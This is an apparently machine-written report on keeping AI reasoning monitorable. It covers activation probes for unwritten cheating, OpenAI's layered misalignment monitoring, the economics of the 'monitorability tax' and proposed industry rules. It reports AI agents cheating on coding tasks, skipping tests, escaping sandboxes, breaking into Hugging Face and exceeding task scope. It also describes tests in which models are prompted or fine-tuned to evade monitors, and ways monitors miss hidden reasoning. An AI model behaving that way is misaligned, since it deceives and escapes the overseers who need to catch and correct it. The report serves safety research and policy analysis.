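A fair objection is that these tools won't work on later models. A probe fitted to one model is useless on another that represents the same concept with different numbers. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles worked on fine-tuned versions of the original model without further training, but a newly pretrained model needs a new oracle. Knowledge of which methods work and when they fail does carry over. Researchers could also run old labelled transcripts through a new model and train a probe on its activations. But the new model would be reading about another model's plan, and its activations may look quite different when it has a plan of its own.

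#### A study of unwritten cheating

Suppose researchers have a model with readable traces and a set of programming tasks on which it sometimes cheats. Hidden tests show when it has cheated, so they don't have to rely on the trace for that. The study could go as follows:

1. Run the model many times and label each episode according to whether it wrote that it would cheat before doing so.
2. Record the activations just before the first such statement, and at similar points in honest episodes. Leave out later tokens, where a probe could simply detect the words already on the page.
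3. Train a probe on some of the tasks. Use honest episodes from other tasks to set the alarm threshold, for example so that 1% of them set it off.
4. Test the probe on new tasks where the model cheated without mentioning it, including runs in which it had to answer without a trace.
5. Give a text monitor the same material, and count the cases that only the probe catches.

The last step guards against the problem of reconstructed text. If the text monitor does equally well, reading the activations has added nothing.

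The study would need many episodes. If the probe caught 60 of 100 silent cheats, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur in fewer than one honest episode in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 honest episodes with no alarms.

#### Detecting the intention or the statement

Labelling is the weakest step in this design. In every training example of cheating, the model went on to write about it. The probe may therefore learn to detect when the model is about to write something like "I'll skip the tests", and miss a model that intends to cheat without writing about it. The Jacobian lens has a related weakness because it detects what a model is disposed to say.

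Researchers can use planted behaviours to distinguish a probe that detects an aim from one that detects statements about it. They could train copies of a model to insert a particular flaw whenever a certain file name appears, with half the copies trained to mention this in their traces and half to leave it out. They would also need text about cheating from a model with no such aim, such as a story about a dishonest coding agent. The following invented alarm rates show how results would differ between the two kinds of probe.

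| Test case | Probe that detects statements | Probe that detects the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Planted aim, written in the trace | 96% | 90% |
| Planted aim, not written | 35% | 84% |
| No aim, but writes about cheating | 80% | 6% |
| No aim, and doesn't mention cheating | 2% | 2% |

A test with only the first and last cases would favour the wrong probe.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model with a planted behaviour of this kind. The model recognises evaluations but doesn't write that it does. The researchers give an activation oracle one of the model's activations and ask whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. They ask the question with the options in each order, because an oracle might favour the option it read last.

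Planted behaviours can mislead researchers too, because the training that creates them can leave obvious marks. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using models trained on a mix of the secrets and ordinary chat. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that was trained on synthetic documents about cheating on programming tasks and then learned to cheat through RL. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" when the model began ordinary coding tasks, but many of these words had already appeared after the document training and before the RL, so they may partly reflect the documents rather than what the model was inclined to do. The researchers also counted words from a fixed list related to deception, which is easier than noticing an unknown problem among thousands of word lists.

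Even if a tool correctly detects a concept, the model may not be using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage, and the lens showed "Spanish" both when the model named the language and when it continued the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Researchers should therefore remove or replace a suspected sign of intent and check whether the misbehaviour changes. A probe that hasn't passed this test can still be a useful alarm, but it would not show why the model misbehaves.

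Anwar and colleagues found that monitorability training also improved how well activation probes predicted unsafe behaviour, so it might make activations easier to read, as well as traces.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI already uses activation monitoring to look for misalignment in its own models. It expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, which began in evaluations where its misalignment monitors weren't running. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers, numbered 0 to 3.

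Activation probes form layer 0. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. When the probes flag an agent, a language model at layer 1 reviews that agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the model finds something suspicious, an investigative agent at layer 2 reconstructs what happened and can read the flagged agent's whole history. For sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

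According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. This sample can reveal a kind of misbehaviour that the probes miss, but it catches few of the individual episodes. Suppose the probes flag 80% of bad episodes and the reviewer recognises 90% of those it sees. Together they catch 72%, and the random sample raises this to only about 73%. But if the probes missed one kind of misbehaviour completely, 45 episodes of it would give a 90% chance that at least one reached the reviewer.

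The probes do not cover some of the most important work, for which OpenAI still depends on models that read text. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described activation classifiers that ran on every token as the first stage of its new monitoring. By October, OpenAI was sending frontier RL runs and internal Codex traffic straight to the reviewer, bypassing the probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026). The article attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes" without explaining further.

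That reading takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much as the activity it monitored, with large differences between workloads. Probes use so little that the later monitoring layers presumably account for most of this.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, a model in training used a flaw in the handling of DNS, the internet's address system, to get online. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

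These are the company's own figures, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. OpenAI had expanded the system in response to that incident, so the replay can't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar one. The September alert is better evidence because it came from a real escape. But it came during a training run, and if frontier runs already skipped the probes by then, the models that read text raised the alert. Alert times also don't show how many incidents the system missed.

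OpenAI doesn't present the probes as a replacement for readable reasoning. The company writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that effective monitoring depends on monitorability.

### How close the tools are to replacing traces

According to Henry, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The Hugging Face incident had all of these features, and Henry thinks nobody read the activations partly because the tools are immature.

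Goodfire is more hopeful. Its essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Henry discusses, claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Goodfire acknowledges that its figures come from preliminary audits and that its one example from a trillion-parameter model is a hand-picked slice. Even if the claim holds up, it wouldn't settle DeepMind's doubt, because someone who understands most of a model's neurons individually may still be unable to tell what the model is trying to achieve over a million tokens.

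The results since December 2025 have weakened DeepMind's objection but not resolved it. Gurnee and colleagues' lens works on large commercial models and finds reasoning that the models don't write down. But the strongest results for oracles and the lens come from planted secrets and test scenarios, and they don't show how often either tool would raise a false alarm in ordinary agentic work. Probes use little enough compute to run on long tasks, but OpenAI isn't sure that its probes catch kinds of misalignment it hasn't seen before.

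An interpretability tool can be useful long before it can replace reading the trace. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, argues that interpretability adds value as one layer of defence if it has some signal and its errors differ from those of the other layers. Suppose a trace monitor misses 20 of 100 bad episodes, and a probe misses half of all bad episodes. If their errors are independent, only about 10 episodes escape both. But if the probe has learned to detect written statements of intent, it may miss the same 20 episodes and add nothing. So even a developer that plans to keep reading traces has reason to care whether probes can detect unwritten intentions.

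To find out, researchers need both a frontier model's activations and its original traces, and few people outside the large developers have had access to either. That may be starting to change. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse its models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

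## The monitorability tax under competition

Until tools that read activations are ready, developers that want to oversee their models need readable reasoning. The monitorability tax is the capability, money or speed that a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable. Because competitors may not accept this tax, a developer's willingness to accept it depends on how large it is and on what the developer would lose by refusing.

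### What a developer gives up

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues used the term "monitorability tax" mainly to mean that developers should give up training against the chain of thought, even though such training had briefly improved their agent. They also expected the tax to include deploying slightly weaker models or spending more on inference, the computation a model does when it answers. Because tokens are expensive, developers have an ongoing commercial reason to shorten chains of thought or to choose architectures that do more computation per token.

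| What the developer gives up | Why this helps monitoring | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training on the trace | The model doesn't learn to leave misbehaviour out of it | None for a frontier model |
| Cheaper inference | A smaller model writes out more of its reasoning | A chart for one family of test models |
| Efficient architectures | More intermediate results have to pass through text | None |
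| Better text prediction | The model needs written steps for more tasks | None |
| Time | The developer can test and repair the model before going further | The length of some pauses, but not their cost |

Better text prediction is the hardest of these to give up. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for OpenAI's finding that base models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. Much of the capability gain in each new generation of models comes from lowering perplexity, so a developer could avoid this loss of monitorability only by slowing its own progress. draganover asks developers to take the much smaller step of publishing how perplexity relates to capability without a chain of thought in their models.

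No developer has published how much looping saves. Kahn reports that it can considerably reduce the computing power a model needs for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of frontier models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives an estimate of the gain in capability, obtained by asking Fable, an Anthropic model. In that estimate, doubling a model's layers by looping was worth 0.03 of a generation, compared with 0.252 for doubling the number of separate layers, where one generation is a step like that from GPT-4 to GPT-5. These figures are a language model's guesses, and they varied widely between tasks. If they are roughly right, a developer that refused to loop would lose little capability, though it might still lose a good deal of money.

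Some unusual designs may not reduce monitorability. Google's DiffusionGemma, which drafts many tokens at once, scored about as well as the corresponding Gemma model on OpenAI's monitorability tests, although it wrote less reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* suggests that this may be partly because the model worked through these tasks in many successive blocks of text, passing its reasoning from one block to the next in readable form. The researchers still suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways nobody can read. But a developer that rejected the design to protect monitorability would have given up the design's advantages for a benefit that these tests don't detect.

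Running monitors is a separate expense. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it covers, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes as a "severe efficiency tax". OpenAI would need to monitor its agents' actions even if their reasoning were unreadable, so only part of that 20% can be attributed to readable reasoning.

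### Trading model size for longer reasoning

The extra inference compute is the only part of the tax that researchers have measured directly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's summary of Guan and colleagues' study, describes a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude. The researchers trained each model with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran it at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. They compared the monitorability of models that scored equally well on tests of science, competition mathematics and programming.

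A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. The researchers expected this difference in monitorability because a larger model does more computation per token and so has more opportunity to reason without writing anything.

The small model needs more compute because it writes many more tokens. Suppose a large model uses 200 billion parameters per token and writes 1,000 tokens, while a small one uses 50 billion and writes 8,000. The small model then does twice as much computation. If it produces tokens three times as fast, the user still waits about 2.7 times as long. OpenAI's comparison left out waiting time, which matters commercially. Инк points out that longer reasoning can raise costs and delays for companies that process millions of requests.

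OpenAI shows the size of the tradeoff in a chart and summarises it as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability", without giving figures in the text. It uses "monitorability tax" for two different things. A developer that would otherwise have run the large model briefly needs extra compute to get about the same capability from the small one. A developer that would have spent that compute anyway, on longer reasoning by the large model, loses a little capability by switching. Adding the two together would overstate the tax, because each is measured against a different alternative.

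The measurement has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results differed noticeably from the others'. They tested capability on tasks similar to the training tasks, so the loss could be larger on other kinds of tasks. The trade also works only where the large model would have run at low effort. On problems that require the largest model's full effort, a smaller one may not match it, however long it reasons.

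Asking the model follow-up questions is a more selective way to use compute for monitorability. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" while its earlier reasoning was still in context, then gave the monitor the new reasoning trace. This improved monitorability on average, especially when the model had first reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply without the reasoning behind it.

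A developer can limit these questions to suspicious episodes. If questioning an episode takes half as much compute as the original task and the developer questions 5% of episodes, total compute rises by only 2.5%. However, OpenAI called the results preliminary, and they come from o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-6 Astra has much more control over its trace than those models and might reveal less when questioned.

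### Whether the tax is worth paying

Readable reasoning lets developers find some problems while they are still easy to fix. In the training run that Baker and colleagues studied, the monitor found the test-skipping trick before any researcher did, and the early-exit trick at about the same time. It also found tricks that worked on only a few tasks, such as copying expected answers out of test files. People are more likely to miss these because they appear less often. The researchers could then repair the faulty tasks during training, so the model would stop getting rewarded for the same cheating for the rest of the run.

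Traces also help explain what went wrong, as they did after the Hugging Face attack and in AISI's cyber tests of Astra. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its reasoning, Astra often recognised the scope of its task but went beyond it anyway, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. Attacks did fall substantially, however, when the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope.

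The main objection is that a company that accepts the monitorability tax may lose business to one that doesn't, so more of the world's work would go to models that are harder to oversee. A company can reduce this loss by accepting the tax only where the stakes are high. For example, if a quarter of its inference compute goes to agents with access to sensitive systems, doubling the compute for those agents raises the total by 25%, compared with 100% for doubling it for every user.

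Another objection is that the money might buy more safety elsewhere. Stronger isolation, for instance, limits the damage a model can do regardless of what it writes. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required stricter separation between its research systems and the internet, and began continuously testing those barriers by having its own models attack them. But readable reasoning makes some other safety spending more effective. Guan and colleagues found that monitors of o4-mini improved faster with additional compute when they could read the trace. A developer that lets its traces become less readable may therefore get less from the compute it already uses for monitoring.

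Traces can also give false assurance, as in AISI's exercise where a monitor missed more violations when it could read the reasoning. If that were typical, developers who made sacrifices to keep traces readable would get worse monitoring in return. Exame notes that in other tests, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, the trace sometimes exposed problems that were not apparent from the actions. One precaution is to run two monitors, only one of which sees the trace, and to investigate whenever either raises an alarm. A plausible excuse in the trace then can't cancel an alarm about the actions, though reviewers will have more false alarms to check.

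Better scores on monitored tests can't by themselves justify accepting less monitorable models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra produced about half as many higher-severity misalignment flags as Sol, according to Financial Express. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on its reasoning traces, some of the decrease could be because those traces were less informative.

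Accepting the monitorability tax may keep traces useful for only a short time, if it works at all. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan and that, within a year, traces will very probably no longer be adequate for OpenAI's current use of them. This weakens the case for accepting the tax indefinitely, but not for accepting it while other methods improve. A developer that accepts the tax without also funding those methods would only postpone the problem.

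### A two-developer example

A developer might agree that readable reasoning is worth its price and still refuse to pay. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows why.

Suppose developers A and B both keep their models' reasoning readable, and call each one's position 0. If A drops readable reasoning, it gets a cheaper or more capable model, which moves 4 units of business from B to A. B loses another 1.5 because A's model makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident could harm B too. A loses *c*, which includes its share of the added risk and any other losses from being less able to oversee its model.

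If only A drops readable reasoning, A ends at 4 − *c* and B at −4 − 1.5 = −5.5. If both drop it, the business they take from each other cancels out, and each ends at −1.5 − *c*. With *c* = 1.5, the outcomes are as follows, with A's result first:

| | B keeps readable reasoning | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps readable reasoning** | 0, 0 | −5.5, 2.5 |
| **A drops it** | 2.5, −5.5 | −3, −3 |

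A does better by dropping readable reasoning whatever B does. A gets 2.5 instead of 0 if B keeps readable reasoning, and −3 instead of −5.5 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop it and end at −3, although both would have got 0 if they had kept it.

Dropping readable reasoning changes A's result by 4 − *c*, whatever B does. If *c* is greater than 4, each developer does best by keeping its reasoning readable, even without an agreement.

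Raising *c* only part of the way does not help in this example. At *c* = 3.5, both developers still drop readable reasoning, and each ends at −5 instead of −3. If the increase came from fines or compensation, someone else would receive the money, but the models would be no easier to monitor.

Reducing the commercial advantage has the same effect as raising *c*. If dropping readable reasoning moved only 1 unit of business, a *c* of 1.5 would make keeping it the better choice. Research that makes readable models cheaper or more capable can therefore change a developer's decision even if the developer cares no more about safety than before.

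The outcome can also change if the developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each keeps readable reasoning until the other drops it, then drops it for good. With *c* = 1.5, A gains 2.5 by dropping it first but loses 3 in every later round. If there is always a 60% chance of another round, the expected later loss is 3 × (0.6 + 0.6² + ...) = 4.5, so A does better by keeping readable reasoning. The same holds for any chance above about 45%.

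This works only if each developer can see what the other has done. A developer that wrongly believes its rival has dropped readable reasoning would drop its own in response. Pachocki pointed to this danger when he warned that confused reporting about Astra might start a race.

#### When the cost depends on the rival

So far *c* has been the same whatever the rival does, but a developer may face less criticism for following a rival than for going first. Suppose *c* is 4.5 for a developer whose rival keeps readable reasoning and 3 for one whose rival has dropped it. If both keep it, neither gains by dropping it. But if one drops it, the other does better by following, ending at −4.5 instead of −5.5. Once both have dropped it, neither can do better by going back alone. This supports the concern about precedent in the dispute over Astra's looping, because one company's decision to drop readable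 reasoning can lower *c* for everyone else.

OpenAI has a written policy of this general kind. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would not do so lightly and would keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective". The policy covers safety requirements in general, not readable reasoning specifically.

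### What makes dropping readable reasoning costly

#### Liability

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise their models to gain capability. If courts or regulators treated the loss of readable reasoning as carelessness, a developer would have to weigh possible damages against the commercial gain.

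Liability could also have the opposite effect, because a trace showing that an agent recognised an attack was out of scope could help a victim's case against the developer. A company that expects to hand over its traces in court may prefer that they contain less. Liability therefore raises *c* only if lacking an informative record hurts a developer at least as much as having an incriminating one.

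#### Customers

Customers mostly push developers to put price, speed and ability ahead of monitorability, because they notice those qualities more. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety closely, wrote in *AI #197* that he would keep using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes because GPT-6.2 Astra had become less useful in many ways. According to eWeek, OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass its monitoring costs directly to customers, so customers have little reason to think about those costs.

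Customers who give agents access to valuable systems have more reason to ask for monitorability. But developers often show them only summaries of the reasoning, so they can't easily check how monitorable a model is. They would have to rely on published test results or an outside assessor.

#### Incidents

By November 2026, people knew of many incidents involving AI systems. O'Keefe and Winter list attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and the software service RubyGems, a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department, and Google's Gemini breaking out of a third-party test environment and hacking several companies.

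Such incidents raise *c* only if people connect them to poor monitorability. That connection is weak for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running at the time, so the obvious lesson for a developer is to run its monitors more widely. The connection would be stronger for an incident that a monitor missed because the trace was empty.

#### A developer's own oversight

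Developers have their own reasons to want models whose reasoning they can read. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. Under the rules it announced in August, if a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With less informative chains of thought, they would have to pause more harmless work or let more dangerous work continue.

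Less informative traces also make monitoring less cost-effective. Suppose a monitoring system uses 20% as much compute as the agents it covers and catches 90% of bad episodes. If the catch rate falls to 60% because the agents write less, the developer spends 50% more on monitoring for each episode caught.

This drawback is harder for a developer to ignore than the others, since it arises inside the company and doesn't depend on courts or customers. It also grows as companies give more of their own research to AI agents. But it may be small at first, because a slight loss of readability leaves most monitoring intact, while losing the readability that remains could be very harmful. A developer might therefore give up some readability and then stop, which would fit OpenAI's statement that it limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

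### How OpenAI acted in 2026

OpenAI released Astra in September even though its own tests showed that the model was harder to monitor. The example predicts this if OpenAI's commercial gain outweighed its losses. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, called Astra probably the best model he had used, so OpenAI had something to gain. Safety researchers reacted harshly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the looping, if the reports were true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The criticism came two days before the release and didn't stop it.

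However, OpenAI's choice was less simple than the one in the example. It attributes much of the decline to Astra's greater capability. If so, it could not have avoided that part of the decline without making the model worse. It had to decide whether to release a more capable model with less informative traces, and it may have thought that other safeguards made up for the difference. It also published the decline, which gave critics most of their evidence. A company that cared only about its commercial position would have had reason to keep those results private.

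OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets its main requirements by capability. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. A model does not reach either threshold by becoming harder to monitor, although this can weaken the safeguards required at those thresholds.

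OpenAI has sometimes delayed its work for safety reasons despite competition. Before releasing Astra, the company paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. After another model reached the internet through DNS in September, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

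No rival had to agree to stop first. In terms of the example, the incidents had raised OpenAI's expected losses from continuing above its expected gains. But those losses came from agents escaping or exceeding their instructions, and OpenAI did not give lower monitorability as the reason for any of the three decisions. The decisions show that a developer will accept delay to keep its models contained. We don't yet know whether one would accept the same delay only to keep reasoning readable.

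OpenAI also seems to have stayed competitive despite the delays. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that by 19 November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The new Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities and trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index. This suggests that holding back one model hurt OpenAI less than the example assumes, though capability scores don't measure how many customers it lost in the meantime.

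There is less evidence about OpenAI's rivals. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report, relays claims that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed using recurrent depth. These claims don't show that either company has adopted the technique, and either could have considered it before hearing about Astra. If they do adopt it, timing alone won't show whether they followed OpenAI or decided independently.

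## Agreements and rules to keep models monitorable

A developer loses less by keeping its models' reasoning readable if its rivals do the same. Since 2025, researchers and companies have proposed several shared rules. Some would only require developers to publish how monitorable their models are. Others would restrict training methods or architectures. The most demanding would stop developers from building more capable models until they can monitor them well enough.

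Delaney, Guest and Araujo considered how such rules could come about in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). One of them summarises the options in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*. Companies could jointly make voluntary commitments. A government could require advanced models to have a monitorable CoT, or buy only models that meet some standard. If such national rules might drive AI research abroad, governments may need an international agreement.

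### Publishing monitorability scores

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results but didn't propose a minimum score. In a January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, similarly recommended that developers create standard evaluations and report the results in model cards "as appropriate". The Forum added that other considerations may override several of its recommendations, so a company could follow the brief and still release a model whatever its monitorability score.

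In a version of their disclosure proposal for the machine learning conference ICML, Davies and Bearman ask developers to report four indicators: how natural the reasoning trace is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the trace improves detection. They also ask developers to give third parties access to traces. They reviewed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none of the three companies reports all four indicators.

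The most detailed plan is Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). It covers any general-purpose model inside a company, including research prototypes, if the model is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Prototypes are included because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product on it. Companies would publish their evidence roughly every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report publicly, leaving out trade secrets.

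Redwood Research also wants companies to test how well a model could evade monitoring if it tried. In one kind of test, testers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then help it complete the side task without a monitor noticing. They first simply ask the model to avoid detection, then search for better prompts, and finally fine-tune it to evade the monitor. Some fine-tuning is necessary because a model might deliberately do badly on the test.

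A developer could game published scores without falsifying anything. Since longer traces are easier to monitor, it could test its model at a higher reasoning effort than most customers use. It could also train the model on tasks that resemble the public tests. An outside assessor could guard against both by choosing the settings and keeping some tests secret.

OpenAI's agreements with four assessors show how outside assessment could work without exposing trade secrets. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess several claims, including that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when evidence has been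 removed and how that affects its conclusions.

### Limits on training against the trace

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers, all else equal, "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'". It wants them to train chains of thought only to produce better outputs and actions. It also declines to recommend that companies publish chains of thought, since public attention might push companies to clean them up. Davies and Bearman's request for outside access conflicts with this position only if access means publication. An assessor could read the chains of thought privately without creating much pressure to make them presentable.

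An assessor could check compliance by estimating the percentage of training attempts that exposed the trace to a grader. The assessor would need a random sample of the graders' inputs and the code that builds them, but could publish only the percentage. OpenAI's agreements already allow assessors to see source code and training data where an evaluation requires it.

This measure would miss indirect pressure on the chain of thought. A developer could penalise long traces, or fine-tune its model on examples whose reasoning contains nothing embarrassing, and truthfully report that no grader had scored the traces' content. An agreement would therefore also have to cover length penalties and the choice of fine-tuning examples.

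A complete ban on training that affects the trace would also rule out some training that may make the trace easier to monitor. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* notes that DeepSeek put considerable effort into keeping its R1 model's reasoning readable. It also mentions a proposal to paraphrase a model's reasoning during training before the model reads it back, so that the model can't learn to rely on private meanings. The Frontier Model Forum is open to process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps, if research shows that its benefits outweigh the loss of monitorability. An agreement could allow such methods if the developer discloses them and keeps a copy of the model from before the training.

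### Limits on architecture

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, at least until interpretability tools provide similar insight. In the summer of 2026, some researchers sought a firmer commitment. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. By August, Mikita Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which Balesni says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

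#### Measuring and checking a limit

Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation with no readable intermediate result, would be a natural measure because a developer can calculate it before training. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep as the deepest open-weight model that reasons in text, which has a depth of about 17,000. Suppose companies therefore agreed on a limit of 34,000. This would rule out the most opaque designs, such as feeding vectors back 1,000 times in the earlier example of a 120-layer model, where each layer counts as 90 steps. But the developer could still triple that model's depth, to 32,400, by running half of the layers five times. A tighter limit would have to be close to the depth of existing models, which companies keep secret.

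Sheffield and colleagues' definition closes some loopholes. For instance, a developer can't lower its reported depth by training a model to encode its internal vectors as ordinary-looking tokens, because those tokens don't count as readable. But the measure doesn't detect when deeply recurrent models that used to communicate in text start exchanging vectors instead. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to disclose separately whether their agents communicate or store shared memories as vectors.

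Redwood Research suggests that an assessor could verify a depth figure without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. Current access agreements would make this difficult. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access", but told its own employees not to share some information with them, including model architectures. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a depth figure that Apollo learned only from interviews, Apollo can report the refusal but not the figure.

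Redwood Research proposes an indirect check that doesn't require anyone to discuss a model's design. It compares how much a change improves the model when it can't reason in writing with how much the change improves the model overall. Suppose past models gained about one point without written reasoning for each point of overall capability. If a new design gains six points without written reasoning and two overall, it has disproportionately improved unwritten reasoning.

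#### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

The forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* contains the main argument for and against limiting architectures before anyone has shown that they do harm. One participant argues that developers should wait, because clear evidence of lost monitorability would make it easier to persuade a company to drop a new design. Another replies that the evidence may come too late. By then, many people will have worked on the model and want to release it, and retraining it with a different architecture would be extremely expensive.

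The reply also warns that a new architecture might improve unwritten reasoning only slightly in the first model, and so look harmless, but make it improve faster in later models. The invented figures below show how long a model can work without writing anything, measured by the time a person would need for the same work. This time horizon doubles with each generation of the standard design and triples with each generation of the new one.

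| Generation | Standard design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 16 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 4 | 32 minutes | 108 minutes |

If measurement error could explain a twofold difference, evaluators would have no clear warning until the third generation. By then, the developer would have spent several years and a lot of money on the new design.

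OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its own monitorability results, which gives this reply some support. However, a limit on architecture would not have prevented any decline in monitorability that came from greater capability.

### A required level of monitorability

Rules about architecture and training only indirectly help overseers catch a model that misbehaves. Several proposals would instead require developers, before going further, to show that they can catch such a model.

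#### The October letter

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees in October 2026, after the company dismissed them. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and believe the company dismissed them for their safety advocacy.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi lists the letter's three main recommendations: that OpenAI bring in outside safety auditors as it had promised, preserve the monitorability of frontier models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. The letter also called for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. Its strictest demand, quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, was that companies relying on monitorability should not reduce it further.

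Taken literally, this rule would be stricter than a minimum score. A company whose monitors catch 95% of sabotage attempts could not adopt a change that lowers the figure to 94%, even if 90% would be enough. If greater capability alone makes traces less informative, the rule would also prevent most progress until developers found another way to oversee their models. Wang may accept that consequence, having also signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

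OpenAI's research leaders agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", in a reply quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The reply did not commit OpenAI to anything if its rivals refused. Zvi points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the recommendations whether or not it was sincere. Its actions since then, including the outside assessments and two proposals for shared limits described below, are better evidence.

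#### A test of sabotage

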